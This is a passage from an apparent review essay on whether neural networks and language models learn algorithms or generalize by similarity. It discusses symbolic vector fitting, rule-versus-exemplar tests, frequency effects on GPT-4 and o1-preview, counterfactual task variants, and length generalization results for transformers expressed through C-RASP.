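They could also edit part of a vector. For −2 + 3 × −4, they subtracted the contribution of 3 in its position and added that of 8, which should change the answer from −14 to −34. Edits of this kind worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 kinds of edit in the six tasks, the average success rate was 90.3%.

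McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks approach symbolic systems without fully becoming them, a view that Smolensky called "limitivism" in 1988. They cite the failed edits as evidence, though some of those failures could come from errors in the fitted vectors rather than from the network.

Another experiment provides better evidence. The researchers trained separate networks to reconstruct a sentence from a language model's activation vector for the sentence's final period. Given vectors from the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the networks reconstructed 71% of complex sentences exactly. Given the fitted symbolic vectors instead, they reconstructed 96% exactly, even though they had trained only on the original vectors. The original vectors therefore seem to contain a symbolic structure plus some deviation from it, which could be noise or could carry other information that the model uses.

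This doesn't establish that GPT-OSS has an algorithm for arithmetic. The fitted vectors record which number is in which position, and the model still has to calculate the answer from them. McCoy and colleagues also fitted the vectors without certain pairings of symbols and positions, then tested them on those pairings. On examples with several new pairings, the fitted vectors worked well above the baseline for the other five tasks but not for arithmetic. The evidence that symbols and positions combine systematically is therefore weakest for the only task that involves calculation.

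Symbolic structure inside a network also doesn't guarantee that the network can handle new combinations. Many studies have found that networks perform poorly when a familiar word appears in an unfamiliar grammatical position. McCoy and colleagues suggest that networks might develop the structure only for combinations that appeared in training. If so, a network could have approximate symbols and still depend on training coverage to succeed.

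### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Some tasks require both learning a rule and memorizing individual cases. English speakers form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule, but have to memorize "went" as the past tense of "go". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses when a single learner can do both.

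In the model, each input is a list of d random numbers, and each label is +1 or −1. A hidden rule labels most inputs by which side of a flat boundary they fall on. The remaining fraction, ε, are "facts" with random labels. The training data doesn't mark which examples are facts. The learner must apply the rule to new inputs and recall the label of every fact.

A learner that can only draw a flat boundary faces an unavoidable trade-off. Even if it found the rule exactly, it would recall only half of the random labels. A kernel machine can do better. When d is large, the results depend on only two properties of the kernel, and a simple kernel with both is

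K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

where ρ is about 1 when an input is compared with itself and close to 0 for two unrelated inputs. The first term lets the machine learn the rule. The second lets it store facts, because squaring almost eliminates the similarity between different inputs. With 1,000 dimensions, two random inputs typically have a ρ of about 0.03 in size, so ρ² is only about 0.001. The machine can use this term to correct its answer for one example with little effect on others.

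Any kernel that includes the second term can recall every fact if training puts almost no penalty on large weights. To learn the rule as well as possible at the same time, the kernel also needs the right balance between the terms. For training that minimizes squared error, Farné and colleagues' result implies that

μ⋆²/μ₁² = π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1

This ratio is about 0.94 when 10% of the labels are random and 1.45 when 20% are. If the second term is weaker than this, learning the rule as well as possible requires a penalty that keeps the machine from memorizing some facts. If it is stronger, the machine memorizes every fact but applies the rule less accurately. With hinge loss, another common measure of training error, no ratio allows the machine to both memorize every fact and learn the rule as well as possible.

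Even at the ideal balance, the machine learns the rule more slowly than the best possible learner would. With a large training set, ten times as much data reduces the machine's error on new inputs by a factor of about three, compared with a factor of ten for the best learner.

Farné and colleagues also trained image networks to distinguish cats from dogs while memorizing random labels for 1,228 pictures of cars. They then froze each network's representation and refitted only its final layer with different penalties on large weights. With a four-layer network's learned representation, the penalty that worked best on new cats and dogs still allowed the network to recall every random label. With a random, untrained representation, the network failed to recall a substantial share of the random labels at the best penalty for cats and dogs. This test is easier than learning irregular verbs in one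 respect, because cars look different from cats and dogs, whereas an irregular verb can look just like a regular one.

The kernel machine represents both the rule and the facts in a single weighted sum of similarities to training examples. Finding that a network has memorized some answers is therefore not evidence that it lacks a rule for others.

### When an approximation counts as an algorithm

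A model's errors can help identify the approximation it uses. The table shows which wrong answers to expect when each of three methods of addition fails slightly.

| Method | 36 + 59 = 95 | 31 + 42 = 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Rough estimate only | 94 or 97, for example | 72 or 75, for example |
| Rough estimate and exact last digit | 85 or 105 | 63 or 83 |
| Column addition with a forgotten carry | 85 | No error of this kind |

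A single answer of 85 fits two of the methods, so researchers would need to compare errors over many sums. Forgotten carries always make the answer too small and happen only in sums that require carrying. A poor estimate can make the answer too large or too small in any sum. With memorization, accuracy would depend on how often each sum appeared in training.

Combining an estimate with a last digit also shows that approximate steps can produce exact answers. Suppose the estimate is always within 3% of the true sum. For sums up to 150, the error is less than 5, so the method is always right and is an algorithm for those sums by the definition used here. For a sum of 950, the estimate could be off by 28, and the method would often fail unless the model also computed the second-to-last digit. Whether the method counts as an algorithm therefore depends on the range of inputs. Llama3-8B makes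 mistakes even within the range that Nikankin and colleagues tested, so its bag of heuristics isn't an algorithm for that range.

This standard may be too strict, since people who know column addition also make mistakes. It is more useful to distinguish a correct procedure carried out imperfectly from a procedure that is wrong for some inputs. More precise intermediate states would remove the first kind of error but not the second. McCoy and colleagues ran this kind of test when they used cleaner vectors in their sentence reconstruction experiment.

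An equivalent test for the bag of heuristics would correct each neuron so that it responds to every prompt its pattern covers. For example, a neuron for even numbers that fails to respond to 226 would be changed so that it does. If the model then answered every sum correctly, its errors would have come from carrying out a sound procedure imperfectly. If it still got some sums wrong, the heuristics themselves would be inadequate.

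## Tests that set rules against similarity

Psychologists had the same dispute about people, and they tried to separate rules from similarity by experiment long before machine learning researchers did. In *Similarity and rules*, Hahn and Chater (1998) asked whether the two processes are distinct, whether they are the only possibilities, and whether experiments can tell them apart.

### How stored knowledge meets a new case

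Using a rule and using similarity can seem to be the same thing. For any rule, we can set the distance between two inputs to 0 if the rule gives them the same output and to 1 if it doesn't. Applying the rule then looks like finding the nearest example, as with the single dial for modular addition. Any method of calculating similarity is also a rule.

Hahn and Chater distinguish rules from similarity by how a mind matches stored knowledge to a new case. The rule "if it barks and is furry, it is a dog" mentions only two properties, and an animal either meets both conditions or it doesn't. When a mind uses similarity, it compares the new animal with a remembered dog. The remembered dog is as detailed as the new animal, and the two can match to any degree.

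| | Stored item as detailed as the new case | Stored item more abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Strict match | Memory that recognizes only old cases | Rule |
| Partial match | Similarity to examples | Some prototypes, such as a list of typical features |

People can use the same stored fact as a rule or as a basis for comparison. "Monkeys like bananas" works as a rule when someone meets a new monkey, and as a basis for comparison when someone guesses that gorillas like bananas too.

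Hahn and Chater block the trick with distances of 0 and 1 by requiring that similarity depend on shared properties, come in degrees, and be highest for identical things. The kernel 1 + xx′ also fails this standard, because it isn't always highest for identical numbers. Anyone who counts every kernel as a measure of similarity therefore can't use this standard to distinguish rules from similarity.

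Hahn and Chater conclude that rules and similarity are not the only possibilities. The table has two other cells, and some processes involve no matching at all. They put ordinary neural networks in this last group because these networks don't store past inputs or match their weights to new ones. Similar inputs do tend to produce similar outputs, but this can happen without any comparison, as when similar rocks make similar splashes. Hahn and Chater also don't count a built-in procedure as a rule, just as the planets' motion fits Newton's laws without the planets using those laws. An algorithm as defined here needs only the right steps and outputs, so a network can run one without following a rule in their sense.

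The results of these tests may not extend to transformers. Attention heads score how well vectors at different positions in the input match, so when a prompt contains labelled examples, a transformer can compare a new case with them directly.

Hahn and Chater conclude that experiments can test a theory that specifies its rules or similarities. But no single experiment can test all rule theories against all similarity theories, because either side can explain almost any result by changing its assumptions about which features people notice. They think several kinds of evidence together might be persuasive. They also suggest a test that, as far as they knew, nobody had tried. Someone who misremembers a rule should make errors across a whole category, while someone who misremembers an example should make errors only on cases near it.

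Some researchers consider extrapolation strong evidence against similarity. If people learn to press a button longer for larger shapes, and then press longer than ever before for a shape larger than any they have seen, they aren't copying the response to the closest example. But this doesn't show that they use a rule, since a network with one input and one output unit would do the same. Extrapolation also counts against similarity only if similarity is defined narrowly, because a kernel machine using 1 + xx′ extrapolates a line perfectly.

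### When evidence becomes the definition

In 2005, the psychologist Emmanuel Pothos proposed treating rules and similarity as two ends of one scale. On this scale, someone who classifies an object by a few of its relevant properties is using a rule, and someone who classifies it by most of them is using similarity.

Hahn objected that Pothos's criterion turns evidence for a process into its definition. Suppose two people see the letter string MSSX and then judge whether MSSSX belongs with it. One counts the edits needed to turn one string into the other, and the other checks the new string against a grammar. Both examine every letter and both say yes, so the criterion doesn't separate them. It can separate them only after further tests, such as MSSSSSSX, which the grammar allows but which is much less similar to MSSX. The second person's first judgement is then classed as rule-based in retrospect,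 although that person was using the grammar from the start.

Pothos replied that a description of behaviour should change as more behaviour is observed, and that any definition of a rule is partly a matter of choice. This reply is reasonable if "rule" only labels a pattern of answers, but less satisfactory if the rule is supposed to explain them.

The same problem arises if researchers define an algorithm as whatever extrapolates. A network that adds correctly up to 20 digits and fails at 21 would count as running an algorithm until someone tested it on 21 digits, even though the network had not changed. Saying that a network extrapolates because it learned an algorithm would also be true by definition, so it would explain nothing. The definition would include the kernel machine that extends a line by comparing examples, and exclude a machine that performs column addition correctly but has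 room for only eight digits. A claim that a network runs an algorithm is about the steps it performs, and extrapolation can be good evidence about those steps.

### The partial-exposure test

In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) adapted the psychologists' methods to machine learning. They chose a definition like Pothos's, in which a rule-based learner uses the fewest features that explain the labels and an exemplar-based learner uses overall resemblance to the training examples.

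In their illustration, objects vary in colour and shape. Green objects are called "dax" and purple ones "fep", whatever their shape. The learner never trains on a green circle and has to name one afterwards. There are three training conditions:

| Condition | Training items | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | green diamond (dax), purple circle (fep) | either | either |
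| Zero shot | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep) | dax | dax |
| Partial exposure | green diamond (dax), purple diamond (fep), purple circle (fep) | dax | either |

In the cue-conflict condition, the learner sees a green diamond called "dax" and a purple circle called "fep", then has to name a green circle. Colour and shape predict the label equally well, so the answer shows only which feature the learner finds easier to use. The partial-exposure condition adds a purple diamond called "fep". Diamonds now have both names, so a rule-based learner can rule out shape and use colour to call the green circle "dax". The purple diamond doesn't affect an exemplar-based learner's answer because it shares no feature with the green circle. The green diamond still favours "dax" and the purple circle still favours "fep".

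Dasgupta and colleagues measure exemplar bias as accuracy in the zero-shot condition minus accuracy under partial exposure. A rule-based learner scores zero.

They first checked the measure on points in a plane, using statistical models whose behaviour they understood. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, scored zero. Gaussian processes, which rely on similarity, scored high, and narrower kernels raised the score. Small neural networks fell in between, and larger ones were more exemplar-based.

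On more realistic data, the networks were clearly not rule-based. A small recurrent network, which reads text one word at a time, learned to judge whether film reviews were positive. The irrelevant feature was whether the review contained the word "film". The network's accuracy on the held-out combination was 84% in the zero-shot condition and 30.1% under partial exposure. An indifferent learner would have scored 50%. The 30.1% reflects a second bias, since the word "film" was easier for the network to learn than the sentiment, and it scored only 19.7% under cue conflict. Accuracy was higher under partial exposure than under cue conflict, so the network made some use of the evidence that "film" was irrelevant.

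Image networks showed a smaller effect. One learned to label photographs of faces as male or not, and was tested on blond men. It scored about 75% when training included no blond people, and about 60% when it included blond women. Across pairs of features, some exemplar bias remained even after the researchers allowed for one feature being easier to learn than the other. The correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label doesn't explain the effect either, because other training mixtures with the same correlation lowered accuracy much less.

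These results fit poorly with the coverage explanation. Diamonds and circles both give "fep" when purple, so the green circle is within 1-coverage under partial exposure but uncovered in the zero-shot condition. The coverage explanation therefore predicts that the extra examples should help. They lowered accuracy instead, although a single shared context is the weakest evidence that counts toward coverage.

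### What a better measure of similarity would do

An exemplar-based learner in this test uses every feature to judge similarity. An interpolator that judged similarity by colour alone would answer "dax" under partial exposure and score zero, as a rule-based learner would.

It doesn't even need to ignore shape. Suppose a kernel machine scores similarity by counting shared features, so that identical objects score 2, and codes "dax" as 1 and "fep" as −1. Under partial exposure, it has to find weights for its three examples that reproduce their labels. The solution is 1 for the green diamond, −1 for the purple diamond and 0 for the purple circle:

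- Green diamond: 1 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 1
- Purple diamond: 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1
- Purple circle: 1 × 0 − 1 × 1 = −1

A green circle shares one feature with the green diamond and none with the purple diamond, so its score is 1, which means "dax" at full strength. The purple circle is as similar to the green circle as the green diamond is, but it has no weight because the purple diamond already accounts for its label. This measure of similarity meets all three of Hahn and Chater's requirements, yet the machine behaves exactly like a rule-based learner.

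Other kernels fall between the two extremes. If similarity starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor s for each feature that differs, the same calculation gives the green circle a score of s in the zero-shot condition and s² under partial exposure. With a narrow kernel (s = 0.3), the score falls from 0.3 to 0.09, which noise could easily overturn. With a broad kernel (s = 0.9), it falls only from 0.9 to 0.81. Dasgupta and colleagues found higher exemplar bias in Gaussian processes with narrow kernels, which agrees with this calculation.

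The test can therefore rule out a learner that weights each example by its overall similarity to the new case. It can also show that a network hasn't come to rely on the relevant feature, as it did for the film reviews. A score of zero cannot rule out interpolation, because interpolation with a suitable kernel produces the same score.

### Learning from weights and from context

Transformers can get information from training, which stores it in their weights, or from a prompt, which supplies it in context. Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) ran the partial-exposure test on both kinds of information in *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*.

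To test generalization from weights, a small transformer was trained on artificial stimuli with two features and fixed labels. It labelled the held-out combination entirely by the relevant feature. To test generalization from context, a transformer was first trained on sequences whose labels changed every time, so that it had to learn them from the examples in its input. When it was then given the partial-exposure examples as input, it chose the two competing labels equally often, as an exemplar-based learner would. It wasn't guessing at random, because it would then also have chosen the third label in the input as often as the other two.

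A language model with 70 billion parameters, by contrast, was partly rule-based. The researchers described objects with colour and shape words and gave them nonsense names. Compared with the model's answers under cue conflict, its answers shifted towards whichever feature the examples in the prompt showed to be relevant. Smaller models shifted less, and one with a billion parameters hardly shifted at all.

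Size alone didn't have this effect on transformers trained on the artificial stimuli. But when Chan and colleagues trained one on sequences that required it to use the relevant feature, it also used that feature on new sequences, so transformers don't always give exemplar-based answers from context. The researchers suggest that natural language provides similar training, but that only larger models benefit from it.

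An interpolator that always measured similarity by colour could not reproduce the large model's behaviour, because the relevant feature was colour in some prompts and shape in others. The kernel machine that counts shared features could reproduce it if it calculated new weights for each prompt. The result therefore rules out a fixed preference for one feature as the explanation, but not similarity in general.

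The models in both studies are more than four years old, and later work has studied related questions with different tests. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) reports that pretrained models can generalize surprisingly narrowly when further training puts new information into their weights, and in some cases generalize better when the same information is in the prompt. This complicates any general claim that weights favour rules, though this study tested a different kind of generalization. In *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026), people extended an invented verb to new sentences by its grammatical form, even when they attached no meaning to it, and language models generalized in a markedly different way. The models could have been using either a different rule or a different measure of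 similarity.

### How common the answer is

Another kind of test changes something that should make no difference. An exact procedure for decoding a cipher works letter by letter, so its accuracy should not depend on whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a string of unrelated words. The letter-counting experiment in which GPT-4 did much better at 30 than at 29 is a test of this sort. It comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, who predicted such effects from the fact that language models train to predict likely text. GPT-4 showed them on several other tasks:

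| Task | What varied | More common | Less common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a shift cipher | the correct answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a list of words | the correct answer | 97% | 53% |
| Encoding a shift cipher | the input | 21% | 11% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | the version of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

One wrong answer suggests how these errors arise. GPT-4 was given the message "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" with each letter shifted 12 places along the alphabet, and decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet". The first four words have the right lengths and the fourth is correct, so the model seems to have used some information from the cipher before continuing with fluent text that didn't match the message.

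The effect rules out an exact decoder whose occasional errors are unrelated to the message, but not a sound procedure with imprecise steps. Suppose the correct word is "cart" and the decoding steps favour it over "card" by 4 to 1, but the preceding word is "birthday", which makes "card" 20 times as likely as "cart". Combining the two favours "card" by 5 to 1, so the answer is wrong. If the steps favoured "cart" by 100 to 1, the answer would be right. More precise steps should therefore raise accuracy, with the remaining errors still concentrated on unlikely messages.

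In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The model often did much better than earlier ones, but its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely messages to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens in its hidden reasoning when the correct answer was unlikely.

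McCoy and colleagues suggest that the bias could enter either as the model writes out each step or as it selects between lines of reasoning, favouring those that end in a plausible answer. The second would leave the decoding procedure intact, and a model that rechecked implausible answers would use more tokens on them.

An interpolator could easily pass this test by placing the 26 letters around a circle and matching each rotated letter to the nearest one, which would decode nonsense as accurately as prose. An interpolator that compared whole messages with familiar sentences would fail. Passing would therefore rule out explanations based on similarity between whole messages, but not those based on similarity between letters.

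### Changing the convention

Researchers can also change the task to a rarer version instead of changing the answers. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. When asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it gave 457.6 instead of 490.2. It also did better on ciphers with a shift of 13 than on ciphers with a shift of 12. A shift of 13 is over 100 times as common in internet text.

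The cipher comparison slightly favors a shift of 13, because the alphabet has 26 letters and moving 13 places forwards or backwards gives the same result. A model that confuses the direction still decodes a shift of 13 correctly but fails with a shift of 12. The arithmetic example doesn't have this flaw.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested such changes systematically in *Reasoning or Reciting?*. They altered a convention in each of 11 kinds of task while keeping the reasoning the same. Models had to add in base 9, run programs in a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, or judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. In base 9, 27 + 35 is 63, because 7 + 5 makes one nine and three left over. A model that adds in base 10 instead answers 62.

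Wu and colleagues also asked the models simpler questions, such as which number comes next in base 9, to check that they had understood the new convention. GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 scored above chance on most of the altered tasks but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. The researchers conclude that the models have some general ability but also rely on procedures that work only under the usual conventions.

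Failure on the base-9 test can rule out a single procedure that takes the base as an input, whether it works by rules or by similarity, but it does not show that the models lacked an algorithm. A simple pocket calculator adds exactly and would fail the test because it cannot change base. Similarly, a language model that tracks the last digit on a circle with period 10 would need a circle with period 9. An interpolator with a space suited to base-10 numbers would fail for the same reason, while one whose space changed with the base would pass.

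Success is also ambiguous, because a model can reach the right answer by working in base 10. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) breaks addition in base 8 into converting the numbers to base 10, adding them and converting the result back. In the base-9 example, 27 and 35 become 25 and 32, which add to 57, or 63 in base 9. A model that writes out these steps can add the way it already does and needs only to convert the numbers. It could do the base-10 addition by column addition, a bag of heuristics or interpolation on the number line.

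Reasoning models have made the accuracy test less sensitive. McCoy and colleagues found that o1-preview scored about equally on common and rare variants of five standard tasks, but differences reappeared when they made the tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with "i", the model sorted them much better into alphabetical order than into reverse order. On shift ciphers with unlikely messages, it did better with a shift of 13 than with a shift of 12.

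The model sometimes needed longer reasoning for the rare version of a task than for the common one, even when its accuracy was nearly the same. When forming acronyms, it scored 100% using the first letter of each word and 99.9% using the second, but the second version took far more tokens. Token counts may be more useful than accuracy for testing newer models, which may make too few errors on such tasks for their scores to differ. But either a longer calculation or a longer search for similar cases would use extra tokens, so the counts show only that the rare version took more work.

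## Tests beyond the trained length, depth and vocabulary

Column addition repeats the same step for every column, so someone who has practised it on five-digit numbers can also add fifty-digit ones. A system that compares whole sums with remembered ones has nothing similar to compare a fifty-digit sum with. Researchers use this difference in structural extrapolation, where they train a network on a limited range of a task's structure and then test it beyond that range. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) treats success on longer inputs as confirmation that a transformer has learned the underlying algorithm.

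| Dimension | Example from training | Example from the test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | adding 15-digit numbers | adding 20-digit numbers |
| Nesting depth | (()) | ((((())))) |
| Number of operands | 4 + 7 | 4 + 7 + 2 + 9 + 5 |
| Set of symbols | do the first and last letters match, using A to M | the same question using N to Z |

These dimensions overlap. Brackets nested five deep take up at least ten symbols, so a network could fail a depth test because of the input's length.

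Results also depend on the range of lengths used in training. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 study by Nogueira and colleagues in which models with 50 million to 3 billion parameters could not add 20-digit numbers after training on 15-digit ones. After training on 30 digits, however, models had some success at 60. Beyond a certain amount, more training data made little difference.

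### A language for methods that work at every length

A transformer can solve a task at one length without having a method that works at all lengths. For example, *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) notes that one can construct a transformer that copies strings of any fixed length. C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024, describes tasks that transformers can solve with a single program for every length. A C-RASP program reads a string of symbols and accepts or rejects it. At each position, it can:

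- check which symbol is there
- count the positions so far at which some condition holds
- add or subtract counts and compare the result with a fixed number
- combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not"

The language has no loops, and in its basic form it cannot refer to positions by number. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues give a program that accepts balanced brackets nested at most four deep. At each position, the program subtracts the number of closing brackets so far from the number of opening brackets. It accepts the string if this difference always stays between 0 and 4 and ends at 0. For (()()), the difference goes 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0, so the program accepts. For ())(, it goes 1, 0, −1, 0, so the program rejects. The same program works for strings of any length.

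C-RASP cannot express parity, the task of checking whether a string has an even number of a's. As a string made only of a's grows, a comparison such as "at least three a's" changes value once and then stays fixed. A count of positions where a condition holds then either stops growing or grows by one per symbol, so any comparison built from such counts also settles. Every C-RASP program therefore gives the same answer on all sufficiently long strings of a's, but the correct answer for parity alternates with each added a. This limit applies to transformers in particular, and the network that Courtois and colleagues trained on parity had a different design, suited to keeping a running count.

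Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* that an idealized learner generalizes to longer inputs on every task that C-RASP can express, once its training inputs are long enough. The learner fits all inputs up to some length perfectly and is biased toward simple networks whose internal interactions depend on relative positions and fade with distance. An extended version of C-RASP covers transformers with position encodings, which mark each symbol's position. The claim that transformers fail on tasks outside C-RASP rests mainly on experiments.

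### Accuracy on 125 tasks

Yang, Veseli and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, on regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize by reading one symbol at a time. They proved which regular languages C-RASP can express and gave an efficient procedure for checking whether it can express a given one.

Very similar tasks can fall on opposite sides of the dividing line. One example uses strings made by joining copies of ab and bbaa. In a bbaa block, the number of b's minus the number of a's is one after both the first and third symbols, so this difference alone doesn't reveal the position in the block. A C-RASP program can tell these positions apart by comparing how many b's so far have raised the difference to one with how many have raised it to two. The two counts are equal after the third symbol but not after the first.

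If the blocks are instead ab and aabb, the a's outnumber the b's by one after the first symbol of either block and after the third symbol of aabb. The corresponding counts no longer help, because every ab block adds to one of them but not the other. No C-RASP program can solve this version, by a criterion that Yang, Veseli and colleagues prove. Transformers generalized to longer strings very differently on the two tasks.

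The full experiment used 125 languages. For each one, the researchers trained small versions of GPT-2 to give the machine's state after every symbol in strings of up to 50 symbols, then tested them on strings of up to 500. They removed the position encodings and put a separator after each symbol so that a network could not just read the state from the latest symbol. Accuracy stayed near perfect well beyond length 50 on languages in C-RASP, but usually collapsed soon after it on the others.

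The researchers tried ten times as much training data on 100 languages, and this pattern did not change. It also held for 50 more complex languages, with training strings of up to 200 symbols and test strings of up to 500. Li and Cotterell had earlier suggested a narrower limit on what transformers generalize, but they tested only three of the languages on which the two accounts disagree and used a different training task.

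From the settings that gave perfect accuracy at trained lengths, the researchers chose each network's size and learning rate by accuracy on the longest test strings. This makes the successes look somewhat better than they would in ordinary use, but also makes the failures more convincing, since none of the many settings they tried avoided them.

The split is strong evidence against the explanation that networks generalize by judging how similar whole strings are. A string of 500 symbols is far from every training string whether or not C-RASP can express the task, so a network that relied on such comparisons should fail in both cases.

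Similarity in a space of counts is harder to rule out. In the bracket task, the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets stays between 0 and 4 however long the string is. Short training strings contain all five values, so longer strings add no new ones. Yang, Veseli and colleagues also prove that every regular language in C-RASP can be built from bracket tasks of limited depth. In parity, by contrast, the count of a's in longer strings can exceed any value seen in training.

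### How long the training inputs must be

Huang and colleagues' guarantee applies once the training inputs are long enough, but it doesn't specify that length. Short inputs may not be enough, because two programs can agree on all short strings and differ on longer ones. For example, a program that accepts everything and one that accepts only strings with fewer than a million a's agree on every string shorter than a million symbols. The second program is barely longer than the first, since a million takes only 20 binary digits to write.

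Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues asked whether one can calculate a sufficient training length from a limit on the size of the correct program. They proved that no general method exists, even for programs like the bracket program that contain one count inside another. The argument has three steps:

1. With such a method, one could decide whether two programs accept exactly the same strings by comparing them on every string up to the calculated length. One could therefore also decide whether a program accepts any string at all.
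2. Any set of equations such as x + y = z and x × y = z can be turned into a C-RASP program that accepts some string if and only if the equations have a solution in whole numbers. The number of times each symbol occurs in the string gives the value of one variable.
3. The method would therefore decide whether any such set of equations has a solution. Matiyasevich proved that no algorithm can do this.

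The theorem concerns the worst case over all programs of a given size, and many individual tasks need only short training strings. The theorem also assumes a perfect learner that sees every string up to the chosen length, so real training can only make the problem harder. For fixed-precision transformers, a sufficient length can be computed, but in the worst case it grows exponentially with program size.

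This means no general rule can establish that a test is long enough. A network that makes no errors at length 500 might be running a program that first fails at length 5,000.

### Why some expressible tasks still fail

C-RASP can express parity if the number of a's is limited, using a program that accepts when there are 0, 2, 4, and so on up to 2k of them. But transformers fail on this task at moderate values of k. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this failure to the amount of training data, and proves that for two restricted versions of C-RASP, the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the program.

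The limited parity program needs a separate case for each even number, so its size grows in proportion to k and the bound grows exponentially with k. A program that checks for more than k a's needs only one comparison, so its size grows with the number of digits in k and the bound grows as a power of k.

They trained the same small transformer on both tasks and tested it on strings two to three times as long as the longest in training. On the threshold task, accuracy was at least 93.8% for every k tested from 2 to 64. On limited parity, accuracy was nearly perfect for k = 2 but fell to 93.1% for k = 4, 84.2% for k = 8 and 74.2% for k = 64.

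These results fit the explanation but test it only loosely. The theorem gives an upper bound, so parity might need far fewer examples than that bound. For k of 16 or more, the networks also made mistakes at trained lengths, so length wasn't the only problem. With k = 32, a string could contain up to 64 a's, but training strings had at most 50 symbols. The network therefore never saw a string that exceeded that limit in training, but had to reject such strings in testing. Its score of 85.6% reflects this gap in the training data as well as any difficulty with parity.

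### Unseen symbols and written steps

C-RASP assumes a fixed set of symbols. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) uses an extension called C*-RASP, which allows an unlimited supply of extra symbols. A program can check whether two of these symbols are the same without having any information about either one, just as a reader can notice that an invented word occurs twice without knowing what it means. In theory, an idealized learner is guaranteed to generalize to new symbols and longer inputs on tasks that C*-RASP can express.

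Kraus and colleagues use this extension to study chain of thought. Earlier work had proved that writing out intermediate steps lets a transformer carry out any computation in principle. But with a fixed set of symbols and standard position encodings, success on longer inputs is guaranteed only for problems in TC⁰, a class that circuits of fixed depth can solve. Much of the difficulty comes from copying arbitrary strings and finding the most recent value of something that has changed several times.

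Kraus and colleagues solve this by changing the notation. Each memory location gets its own label, called a signpost, and the written steps record changes instead of values. Suppose a variable goes from 0 to 1, back to 0, and to 1 again. The record contains two changes from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, so the current value must be 1. The transformer can find it by comparing the two counts, without locating the latest entry. Kraus and colleagues prove that, with this notation and an unlimited supply of signposts, the idealized learner can learn to carry out any computation on inputs longer than those it was trained on.

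In one set of experiments, transformers trained from scratch did not generalize to longer written reasoning on parity, logical formulas or sequences of permutations. Adding signposts and records of changes to the text improved the results. The problems themselves stayed the same, so a network's success on longer inputs depends partly on how researchers write the task down.

### How a model with the right procedure can fail

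A transformer can learn the right procedure and still fail on longer strings because of how it encodes positions. Some transformers learn a separate vector for each position. If all training strings have at most 50 symbols, the vector for position 51 keeps its random starting value and can disrupt the calculation. An unseen symbol can cause the same problem because its vector is also untrained. Researchers can reduce these problems by starting short training strings at random positions, and by using every symbol somewhere in training but not in the role that the test examines.

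Limited numerical precision also causes failures at long lengths. Suppose a network checks whether a string has more a's than b's by comparing the share of a's with one half. In a string of 51 symbols, the smallest majority is 26 a's, a share of about 0.51. In a string of 5,000 symbols, it is 2,501 a's, a share of 0.5002. In half precision, a common 16-bit number format, the values just above 0.5 are about 0.0005 apart, so 0.5002 rounds to exactly 0.5. The network would classify the string as a tie, even though its procedure is correct.

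A network may also run out of computation. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and if it evaluates one level of nested brackets in each layer, a ten-layer transformer cannot evaluate eleven levels in a single pass. If the network writes out its intermediate steps, it is limited by the length of its output instead.

An experimenter can test for these causes by relaxing one limit at a time. If the network, with the same weights, classifies 2,501 out of 5,000 as a tie in half precision but as a majority in higher precision, rounding caused the failure. If relaxing each limit leaves accuracy unchanged, a missing or incorrect procedure becomes the more likely explanation.

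### How a model without it can succeed

A test meant to require extrapolation can fall within the range of the training data when that data is broad. A model that trained on 20-digit sums in a large collection of text isn't extrapolating when it adds 20-digit numbers, even if the experimenter's own examples stop at 15 digits.

Long inputs can also resemble short ones locally. A network needs only the final symbol to decide whether a string ends in b, so similarity to one-symbol examples is enough at any length. Yang, Veseli and colleagues therefore prevented their networks from reading the latest symbol directly.

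Addition is partly local too. Imagine a system that works out each digit of a sum by looking at that column and the two to its right, finding the same three columns in a training example, and copying the digit from there. It can go wrong only when the two columns to the right each add up to 9, because a carry might then arrive from further away. If it always assumes that no carry arrives, it correctly adds about 99% of random pairs of 5-digit numbers, 92% of 20-digit pairs and 64% of 100-digit pairs. In a test on 20-digit numbers, it would look like a system that had learned to add but made occasional mistakes.

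Some similarity-based systems, like the kernel machine that continued a straight line, extend patterns well beyond their examples. Psychologists built such a system to explain how people extrapolate. In *Extrapolation*, DeLosh, Busemeyer and McDaniel (1997) showed people pairs of bar lengths that followed a linear, exponential or quadratic function, then tested them on new lengths.

The associative model ALM links each trained input to its output and responds to a new input based on how close it is to the trained inputs. A second model, EXAM, uses the same stored associations but extends them in a straight line to produce a response.

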